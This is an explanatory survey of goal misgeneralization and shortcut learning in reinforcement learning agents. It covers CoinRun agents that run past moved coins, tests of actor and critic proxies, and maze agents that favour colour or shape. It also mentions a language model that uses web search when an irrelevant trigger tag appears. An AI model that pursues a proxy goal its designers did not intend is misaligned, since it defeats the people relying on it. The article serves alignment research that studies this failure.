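# Spurious visual cues in reinforcement learning agents and the boundary with goal misgeneralization

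## How a trained agent comes to rely on the wrong feature

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it a numerical reward that measures how well it did. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward, but the reward does not show what earned it. If a visible feature of the environment always accompanies the rewarded event during training, the agent can come to depend on that feature, and it may continue to do so in places where the two no longer occur together. A feature that accompanies the reward in training without producing it is called a spurious cue.

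The best-known case comes from a video game called CoinRun, where agents learned to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end and missed it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) treated this as a distinct kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Image recognition researchers had already seen a similar problem, which they call shortcut learning and usually describe in terms of bad decision rules rather than goals.

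### Reinforcement learning from pixels

At each step in CoinRun and related games, the agent receives an observation, a coarse 64 by 64 pixel image of roughly what a human player would see, and picks one action, such as moving right or jumping. The environment returns the next image and a reward, which is usually zero. One run from start to finish is an episode. In CoinRun, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. Only the coin brings reward, and the episode ends when the character takes it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

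The policy is the learned function that maps the agent's observations to its actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a probability for each available action. In these games the reward is not an input to the policy. It affects the network only through the weight changes made during training, and nothing in the image marks the coin as the source of the reward.

The CoinRun agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agents have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely when it turns out worse. According to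 the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is included because its feedback fluctuates much less than raw totals of reward.

In PPO, the current policy plays for a while, the algorithm makes several passes over the collected experience to update the weights, and the new policy plays again. PPO limits how much the training objective can improve from changing an action's probability in one round. Suppose the policy jumped with probability 0.30 and the jump worked out well. With the setting that did best in Schulman and colleagues' comparison, the objective stops improving once the probability of that jump passes 0.36. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, training with the limit averaged 0.82 and training without it averaged −0.39.

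In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and the critic share a network that processes the image. They therefore draw on the same visual features, although each can use them differently. After training, the actor plays without the critic.

### What varied levels teach, and what they leave out

An agent that plays the same few levels repeatedly can do well by memorizing key presses. To prevent this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, in which a program generates each new level from a random number. They presented it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). To demonstrate the problem, they also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. In most of the games, these agents became competent over the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. When the researchers tested them on randomly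 drawn levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing they could use elsewhere.

Training on a large enough variety of levels corrects this memorization. Procgen agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones. In the earlier CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found heavy overfitting (good scores on the training levels, poor ones on new levels) below 4,000 levels and still some at 16,000. Variety helps because a memorized sequence of actions fails when the pit is somewhere else. Across thousands of layouts, the policies that keep scoring are those that jump in response to the pit itself, which also works on levels the agent has never seen.

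Varied training levels don't help an agent separate two features that always appear together. The CoinRun generator changes the platforms, crates and obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 such levels, which can teach an agent to handle pits but not what to do when the coin is elsewhere. An agent can earn much of the score without seeing the coin. To set the bottom of Procgen's scoring scale, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked, and in CoinRun it still collected 5 of the 10 available points, presumably by running and jumping to the right.

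### Two rules, one reward

Each level in the invented example below has three stretches between the start and the right-hand wall. The agent runs across flat ground and jumps over pits and saws. In the training levels, the coin is against the wall, so the agent cannot reach the wall without touching the coin.

| Level | Stretches | Coin | Moves for "reach the coin" | Moves for "reach the right-hand wall" | Reward (coin rule / wall rule) |
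|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, training | flat, flat, flat | against the wall | run, run, run | run, run, run | 10 / 10 |
| 2, training | flat, pit, flat | against the wall | run, jump, run | run, jump, run | 10 / 10 |
| 3, training | saw, flat, pit | against the wall | jump, run, jump | jump, run, jump | 10 / 10 |
| 4, changed | flat, flat, flat | on a ledge above the second stretch | run, jump | run, run, run | 10 / 0 |

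Over the three training levels, both rules prescribe the same moves and earn 30 points out of 30. PPO learns from the moves and the reward, which don't favour either rule, and adding more levels of the same kind changes nothing. The rules prescribe different moves only in level 4. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this contrast formally. The intended goal is what the designers want, here the coin, and a proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as in levels 1 to 3 but not level 4. Adding a few levels like level 4 to training may not help much, because training finds only approximately optimal policies. If one level in a hundred were like level 4, the wall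 rule would still earn 99% of the reward.

A third rule, "keep moving right", produces the same moves as "reach the right-hand wall" in all four levels of the table. Failing level 4 therefore shows that an agent does not follow the coin, but not what it follows instead.

This situation is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training conditions, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. They distinguish this from cases where the spurious cue improves predictions. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs relied on the ink. The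 marks may reflect knowledge that the image of the lesion lacks, in which case the most accurate predictor in training has to use them. In CoinRun, by contrast, a policy that heads for the coin would do just as well in training as one that heads for the wall, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages heading for the wall.

### What breaks the tie

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Goal Misgeneralization* that which rule the agent learns may depend on random effects and on the model's inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make some rules easier to learn than others. Some of these biases come from the architecture. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. A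 fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, learned to use the corners and could only guess when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would not have learned to rely on position in this way, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. The same protection can't be assumed in CoinRun, where further layers on top of the convolutional ones can still use position.

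Evidence from much larger systems is consistent with this. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several robot-control models on identical demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. Some of the models then followed the camera angle when it conflicted with the written instruction, but one, SmolVLA, never did. Replacing only SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language component introduced the fault, and neither the size of that component nor its general quality predicted how severe the fault would be. These models learned by imitation, without reward, so the result is evidence about architecture but not about PPO.

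The training algorithm also affects which feature an agent learns. Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, favours simple functions. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or can be achieved more often. This is a plausible explanation for why an agent learns to move right rather than to reach the coin, though it is hard to predict which features will be simple for a network to learn.

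Chance also affects which feature an agent relies on. D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things, can produce predictors with different shortcuts. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) saw the same in maze agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

### From labels to movements

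The term shortcut learning comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests, which resemble the training data, but fail under more demanding conditions. Their usual example is a network that recognizes cows by the grass. It draws on photographs from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial labelling service on pictures of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", and "cow" was not among its top five labels. A few photographs only illustrate the problem, but Beery and colleagues also measured the effect of unfamiliar surroundings using images from automatic wildlife cameras. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal images from the camera sites it had trained on and 41%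 of those from new sites.

Nobody would say that the cow classifier wants grass, because its label has no influence on which picture it sees next. A policy's output, however, moves the agent, and that movement determines the next image. Over a few hundred steps, a rule for reacting to images produces a path through a level to a particular place. If the agent also avoids pits and enemies on the way, its reliance on a shortcut looks very much like the pursuit of a goal.

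A cue can affect an agent's behaviour as a target or as a trigger. A target is a cue or place that the agent takes varying routes to reach. A trigger is a cue that changes which action the agent takes without being something it moves towards. The camera angle in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment is a trigger because the robot arm reaches for the wrong bowl under the wrong angle, but doesn't try to reach the angle itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web, and attached an irrelevant tag to the training questions that called for a search. When they later put the same tag in front of school arithmetic problems, the model searched the web for 40% of them, compared with 1% without the tag.

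A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the right-hand wall may be aiming for the wall, or it may only be reacting to obstacles as they appear. It reaches the wall by a different sequence of runs and jumps in every level, which suggests that the wall is a target. But a policy that jumps when it sees a pit and otherwise presses "right" would also take a different route each time and finish at the wall, even if the wall had no effect on its decisions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues touch on this distinction when they write that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions, while shortcut learning emphasizes shortcut policies. On the first description, the agent has learned the wrong goal, and on the second, it has learned a way of moving that worked as long as the coin stayed where it was. Both fit the agent's run to the wall, so showing that the first is right would take further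 evidence from its behaviour or from inside its network.

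## CoinRun agents that run to the end of the level and miss the coin

One research group ran most of the experiments that test CoinRun agents with the coin moved. It first published a 2021 preprint by Koch, Langosco and colleagues, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then expanded it into a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues for ICML, a machine learning conference. The preprint describes what the agent learned as both "move right" and "reach the far right end of the level", and treats the two as much the same. The 2022 paper separates them and reports experiments meant to decide between them. Other researchers have since repeated the basic test with their own agents, though they have not all counted successes the same way.

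### Moving the coin

In the basic experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on ordinary levels, where the coin lies against the right-hand wall. They then stopped training and ran the agent in newly generated levels, with the coin at a random place within its reach. The agent still jumped over the hazards and reached the right-hand end with little trouble, but often without touching the coin. They saw the same behaviour with ten random seeds.

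In an ordinary level, touching the coin ends the episode. An agent that reaches the end of the level without touching the coin is therefore in a situation that never occurred in training, because the game continues. Shah and colleagues published videos in which their own CoinRun agent keeps dodging monsters until the time runs out. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show another agent that jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is in view behind the agent.

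Some agents could not go back for a missed coin even if they responded to coins. Langosco and colleagues' network has no memory and receives one image at a time, so a coin that has left the screen cannot affect its next action. But a lack of memory doesn't explain why an agent would ignore a coin it can still see, as in Armstrong and colleagues' example, or why Shah and colleagues' agent, which has a memory, also misses coins.

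Langosco and colleagues distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, the agent reaches the end but misses the coin. Their conference slides illustrate a capability failure with an agent given images with altered contrast.

The preprint counts both goal misgeneralization and capability failures in levels with moved coins. The 2022 paper counts goal misgeneralization in those levels, but it counts capability failures in the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. Subtracting its two failure rates from 100% therefore does not give the rate at which the agent collects moved coins. Its capability failure rates show whether a change to training harmed the agent's general skill, but not how often the agent died in levels with moved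 coins.

### Coins collected by accident

The number of missed coins does not show whether the agent ignores them, because an agent crossing a level from left to right will often run into a coin that has been placed randomly. In an invented example, an agent collects the coin in 58 of 100 such levels. If an equally skilled agent that could not see the coin would have collected it in 56 of those levels, seeing the coin accounts for only about two of the 58.

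Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent misses a coin it cannot see, which gives a baseline for a policy that ignores the coin entirely. Agents trained only on ordinary levels missed the coin slightly less often than this. The paper's statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" is therefore a little stronger than the measurement supports. The coin may attract the agent weakly at close range, or it may just disturb the agent's movements, for example by making a jump more likely, and so happen to produce a few more collisions with the coin.

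Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, which, like PPO, learns from the current policy's own play. They trained with ten random seeds, kept the best-performing weights from each run and tested them over 1,000 episodes. When they made the coin invisible, the average reward stayed nearly the same. They conclude that the agent gets its reward by running into coins on its way to the end of the level, not by navigating towards them.

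Armstrong and colleagues retrained the standard agent to compare it with their own method, ACE. Like Langosco and colleagues, they used 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their cruder baseline, a script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, collected the coin in 55.50% of levels.

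With that many levels, sampling error would shift the agent's score by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the gap of 3.63 points is real. But it doesn't measure how strongly the coin attracts the agent, because the agent's better survival could account for the whole gap, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. The script makes no attempt to avoid monsters or lava, and a policy that survives longer will run into more coins even if it never responds to one.

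| Study | Agent | Compared with | Result with moved coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | PPO, no memory | an agent to which the coin is invisible | misses slightly fewer coins than the baseline |
| Shah and colleagues | V-MPO, with memory | the same agent with the coin invisible | nearly the same average reward |
| Armstrong and colleagues | a retraining of the standard agent | a script that moves right at random | collects 59.13% of coins, against 55.50% |

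The studies agree that an agent trained on ordinary levels collects a moved coin mainly when the coin is in its path. They disagree about whether seeing the coin has any effect. Shah and colleagues' result implies that any effect is close to zero, while Langosco and colleagues' result suggests a small one. Coin placement may partly explain the difference. Shah and colleagues pick a horizontal position and drop the coin until it lands on something solid, whereas Langosco and colleagues place it at a random accessible location. The algorithms, networks and scores also differ, so it is not possible to tell from these studies which difference matters.

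The scores are also hard to compare directly. Armstrong and colleagues' agent failed to collect the coin in 40.87% of levels, but that figure includes levels in which it died or got stuck, so the rate of goal misgeneralization must be lower. They note that their score is quite different from Langosco and colleagues'. An author of the earlier paper confirmed to them that the two studies used different baselines, and considered the new scoring method reasonable.

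More recent work on Procgen shows how much such figures depend on the details of a test. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that a policy choosing its actions completely at random earned 3.28 points out of 10 in ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the end, so it reached the coin in about a third of them. Trained networks earned 5.72 points on new levels when the agent drew each action according to the network's probabilities. When it always took the most probable action, the same networks earned 3.57, which Keshari could not distinguish from random play.

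One possible explanation is that an agent that chooses actions without randomness can repeat a failing sequence of moves forever. In a test with moved coins, such a run would count as a capability failure, although a little randomness might have let the agent reach the end of the level. Keshari's networks had trained for only 8 million steps, so how an agent chooses actions probably matters less for the agents in the table. Even so, a comparison of two CoinRun agents should use the same rule for choosing actions in both.

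### Moving some of the coins during training

Both research groups also changed the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in between 0% and 20% of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and randomizing more reduced it further. In the preprint's version of the experiment, the rate of misgeneralization at 2% was roughly a third of the rate at 0%.

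This effect is surprisingly large, given how little reward a policy that simply runs right loses when few coins are moved. Ignoring deaths, a policy that missed the moved coins as often as Armstrong and colleagues' script would lose about 0.9% of the reward (0.02 × 0.445), yet training mostly steered the agents away from running right. A likely reason is that heading for the coin earns more reward in the levels where the coin is moved and loses none in the other 98%, where the coin is at the end anyway.

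This does not make 2% a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the original experiments as training with no levels that distinguish the two goals. In simpler grid games, they varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%.

During training, Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last 20% of the level instead of scattering a few of them anywhere. In later tests, the agents collected coins throughout the level and were still good at avoiding monsters and obstacles. They had never seen a coin in the first 80% of a level during training, so they must have learned to respond to the coin itself rather than to one part of the level. The result also shows that the coin is not too small or indistinct for an agent to learn to find.

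Shah and colleagues call this "mild diversity" in coin position. Their positions go up in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin was at 80%, 90% or 100%, and it lay short of the end in about two levels out of three. Still, a policy that ran right would lose about 30% of the reward if it touched those coins by accident as often as Armstrong and colleagues' script did. The pressure to respond to the coin was therefore much stronger than in Langosco and colleagues' training with 2% of the coins moved.

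### What the critic responds to

An agent that is not guided by the coin may be guided by the wall at the end of the level, which is tall, faces left, and always stood beside the coin in training. In the ICML version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues wrote that the run past the coin "demonstrates" that the agent learned to move right. In a later version, they wrote only that it "suggests" this. "Suggests" is the better word because an agent heading for the wall would also run past the coin.

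The earlier paper *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of what CoinRun networks can detect. The researchers studied an agent trained with PPO for around 2 billion steps, which failed only about one level in 200. They broke the activity of one layer into components and looked at the image patches that activated each component most. One component responded to coins, another to long left-facing walls, and others to buzzsaws and the edges of platforms.

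Hilton and colleagues then traced how these components affected the critic's estimate, which in CoinRun is the chance of completing the level, reduced slightly for delay. Coins raised the estimate. Once, the network falsely detected a coin when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

So a critic can learn to use the appearance of a coin. But the coin was always at the end of the level in these images, and the network may have relied on the coin and its surroundings together. Its response to coins in ordinary levels was also a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. When the coin is moved, the same published network ignores it and runs to the right, hitting the coin only by chance.

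Langosco and colleagues examined their agent's critic with attribution maps, which show how much the critic's value estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out in both ordinary and changed levels, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. The direction of the effect was hard to interpret, as buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. From the maps alone, the researchers concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

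They then tested the coin's effect more directly and found that, across 950 images, it made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. This fits the maps and suggests that the occasional response to the coin has little overall effect. It doesn't contradict the result from Hilton and colleagues, who used a different network, a slightly different version of the game and levels with the coin in its usual place. On this evidence, the critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent relies mainly on the end wall to predict that reward is near.

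### Running through the wall

The critic does not choose the actions, so its response to the wall does not show whether the actor is heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could run through it. A policy that aims for the wall would not be expected to continue past it. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases and kept going, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall.

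The result favours "move right" over "reach the wall" as a description of the actor. The agent did not stop at the wall in any of the 114 cases. If the cases were independent, this would be unlikely for an agent that stopped there more than about 3% of the time.

One weakness of this test is that agents never had to learn to stay at the wall, because training episodes always ended when they reached the coin beside it. A policy that used the wall to navigate might still continue right after reaching it, because moving right was almost always correct in training. A stricter test would place the wall on the agent's left, so that the agent would have to move left to reach it. If the agent still went right, it could hardly be heading for the wall.

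The difference between actor and critic makes sense given what each has to learn. The critic estimates future reward, which training discounts by a factor of 0.999 per step. A coin worth 10 points therefore counts for about 9.5 when it is 50 steps away and about 7.4 when it is 300 steps away. The critic's estimate has to depend on how close the end of the level is, and the appearance of the wall is a good sign that it is near. The actor only has to pick the next action, which on flat ground is to move right at either distance.

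The critic's reliance on the wall may have helped teach the actor which direction to move. PPO uses the critic's estimates to evaluate each action. If these estimates are higher near the end wall, steps to the right tend to score better than steps to the left. The actor could then learn to move right without learning where the wall is. Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it shows how two parts of one network can learn different proxies from the same reward.

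So neither the actor nor the critic alone is enough to show what the agent pursues. A researcher who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, and would expect it to stop there.

The actor does respond to the wall, though. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level could request its next action from a more capable agent. In one version, it did so whenever the probability of its preferred action was unusually low compared with ordinary levels. In levels where the coin had been moved, the agent requested help most often at the far right wall, which was the only place it did so repeatedly.

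The agent therefore seldom became less certain as it ran past the coin, which is consistent with the coin having little influence on it. Its uncertainty at the wall shows that the actor's output changes there, but doesn't necessarily mean that the wall was its destination. The agent had never been at the wall with the game still running, so the missing coin and the lack of further progress were both new to it.

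### A direction is not a place

If "move right" is the correct description, CoinRun is an awkward example of a spurious cue, because "right" is a property of the agent's actions, not an object in the image. This is why Koch and colleagues called it an "action space proxy". The agent still needs to see pits and monsters to get through the level, but those are real obstacles, and avoiding them is part of the skill that training was supposed to teach.

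The goal of moving right also has no end state, whereas the goal of reaching a wall is achieved when the agent gets there. This difference doesn't show in an ordinary level, because the solid wall stops the agent either way. The 2022 paper makes this distinction in CoinRun, calling the actor's proxy directional and the critic's a location proxy.

Whether moving in a direction counts as a goal depends on how broadly one defines "goal". Langosco and colleagues say they mean goal-directed behaviour in general, not only the pursuit of particular end states. On that reading, one can write "move right" as a reward, such as one point for every step that takes the agent further right. Armstrong and colleagues instead write the proxy as a reward the agent receives once, when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level.

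With a solid wall, an agent maximizing either of these rewards would run to the end and miss the coin. With a permeable wall, only the reward for each step gives the agent a reason to keep running, so it is the only one of the two that accounts for what the agent did in the 114 cases. But a policy that presses "right" by default and jumps over obstacles would have done the same.

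## Colour against shape: which feature of a goal object maze agents follow

The CoinRun agents' proxy goal was a direction of movement, which does not appear in the image. Langosco and colleagues also tested a case where both possible goals, colour and shape, were visible features of one object. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed the agent in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went to the gem, as if it had learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

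Two later experiments complicate this result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and traced much of the apparent preference for yellow to how computer images store colour. In a May 2026 experiment with different objects, shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did, and an agent's choices were regular enough to predict from its training history.

### The yellow gem and the red line

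The mazes are a modified version of a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with the yellow line and placed it randomly in each level, so an agent could not reliably find it by heading in a fixed direction or to a fixed corner and had to respond to the line itself. But every line in training was yellow, so an agent received the same reward whether it had learned to go to the yellow object or to the line. Langosco and colleagues call this observation ambiguity, because several features of the image identify the goal and only the test separates them.

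The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Occasionally, the agent got stuck in a corner instead.

In CoinRun, the agent should clearly have taken the coin, because the coin still brought reward after it was moved. The maze test contains no yellow line, and the training reward did not show whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues therefore claim only that the agent's choice is goal misgeneralization if its designers wanted it to collect lines. If they wanted it to collect yellow objects, the same choice would be a success.

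### Lines the agent could not see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the original code and found a problem with the images. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The surviving objects were one to four pixels in size. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

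An agent that can see only the gem will probably go to it, whichever feature it learned. With these rates of disappearance, an agent that always reached the only visible object and otherwise chose at random would take the gem in 65% of levels without preferring it. If the agent instead chose the gem whenever it could see both objects, it would take the gem in 85% of levels when the two vanished independently, and in 90% when the gem vanished only where the line did too. The measured 89% is therefore about what a strong preference for the gem would produce.

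The missing lines do not fully explain the result, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that they weaken it, because about half the levels offered no real choice. They also suggest that an agent trained with an often invisible goal might learn a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as learn to approach the line.

They removed these problems by building a simpler maze. It always has five squares on a side and no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, and ended the test episode when the agent reached either object. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train hundreds. The first agent they trained to find a yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment.

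### A hundred agents with different seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the random seed. The seed sets both the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on, so differences between agents could come from either or both. They tested all the agents on the same 1,000 new levels.

The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent that took far more than 4 steps had lost some of its skill, so its choice of object was weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization.

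Here, "prefers" means only that the agent reaches one object first more often than the other. As in CoinRun, an agent can touch an object by accident, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured a baseline with an invisible object. An agent heading for a yellow line touched the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treat 80% as a full preference. The 89% from the original test is not directly comparable with this figure, because it comes from different mazes and leaves out some unavoidable contacts.

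Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and kept their skill when the maze held a red line and a yellow gem. Several others were just as skilled but had no preference. Many of the same agents preferred the line when it was green instead of red, while others still preferred the gem. Some agents lost much of their skill when the line was blue.

If the agents had simply learned "yellow", the change from red to green should have made little difference, because neither colour is yellow. Agents that had learned "line" should have chosen the line in both tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how digital images represent yellow.

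### Yellow as red plus green

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue channel, so a network can find a yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one. Against a black background, the test objects appear in the channels as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
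|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect the red line. It goes to the yellow gem because the gem is the only object it can find, and an observer might conclude that it follows colour more than shape. Given a choice between a green line and the gem, the same agent can detect both, and the green line looks exactly like the training object in that channel. An agent that relies on the red channel would miss the green line but detect the red one.

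Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through colour, and that an arbitrary choice of colour channel decides the outcome. But the agents that preferred the green line to the yellow gem had presumably learned something about the line's shape as well. The two objects have the same value in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to a high value there would have no basis for preferring the line.

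The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were spread unevenly over the three colour channels. This could make one channel more useful than another and explain why the red and green lines gave such different results. To check, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more similar, as expected if the textures had caused the difference. When these agents could choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. This suggests that the agents had learned to use both channels.

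### What the channels leave unexplained

If this account is right, individual agents that choose a green line over a red one are relying on the green channel, so they should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a clear relationship between the two preferences across their 100 agents, though it was weaker than they had expected. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem (R² = 0.56).

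One agent, called Agent-8894 after its random seed, contradicts the simple version of the account. It preferred the green line to the red line, which suggests that it used the green channel, but it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. An agent relying only on the green channel would not have detected the red line. The researchers suggest that this agent learned about both colour and shape, and that it favours lines more strongly than it favours green.

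A more serious difficulty comes from 100 agents trained to find a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one channel, so the agents had no arbitrary choice of channel to make, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line is identical to the training line, yet about half the agents chose the gem, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

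One possible explanation is that some agents learned to avoid green as well as to approach red. The yellow line contains green, which the training line did not. Another test gives this idea some support. Given a choice between a red line and a blue or green one, some agents trained on red took the red line more than 80% of the time, which is more often than accidental contact should allow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents avoided the other line, perhaps because they treated it as a wall.

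Colour channels therefore explain a good part of the original result. But an agent can also combine several channels with shape, and can move away from an unfamiliar colour, so "follows colour" and "follows shape" are both poor descriptions of such behaviour.

### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for unusual agents by training 512 to find a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so agents can detect it in more ways than they can detect yellow. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

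Most differences between these agents would not have shown up in training. Two of them treated a yellow line as equal to the original white one, as though they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 had no preference among colours and did well in every test. Agent-2875 strongly favoured purple lines, but did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its skill.

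With 1,000 levels per test, chance errors in a single agent's score are only about three percentage points either way, so a strong preference like this is a real property of the agent. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 90 to one in 20,000. The researchers also searched the results for anything unusual, without deciding beforehand which oddities would count.

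Even so, the 512 agents show the limits of testing a single trained network. A developer who had trained only Agent-439 could have concluded that this training procedure produces agents that look for gems, while one who had trained almost any other agent would have had no reason to suspect that an agent like Agent-439 was possible.

### Ranking 24 objects

The May 2026 experiment varied the training goal instead of the seed. The researchers trained 298 agents with PPO to reach an object in a maze eight squares wide. The training objects were black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring. Some agents trained on only one goal, and others on one goal and then another. In some cases, the training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

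For the tests, the researchers added green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, none of which had appeared in training. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair and could reach either object or neither.

The researchers summarized each agent's choices using Elo scores, the system that rates chess players. Every object gets one score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent chooses one object over the other. A difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They treated "reaches neither" as another option with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent would more often leave the object alone than pursue it. Most scores were negative, so the agents did not simply go to whatever was in the maze.

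To test whether single scores describe the choices well, the researchers calculated them from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points.

Shape usually had more influence than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. But the strength of each feature varied, and an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape rather than colour, probably because the maze walls were also black.

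Agents often kept preferences for features of earlier goals after training on a new one. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learned to go for crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Averages over all agents with two training goals showed the same pattern.

The outcome was different when the two goals shared a feature. When agents trained on a red object and then on a red cross, their preference for red grew stronger, but they developed a much weaker preference for crosses than agents trained on a red cross from the start. The earlier preference for red already led the first group to the new goal, so they had less need to learn its shape. In these cases, reversing the order of the two goals could considerably change the agent's final preferences, but it had no strong effect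 when the goals shared no feature.

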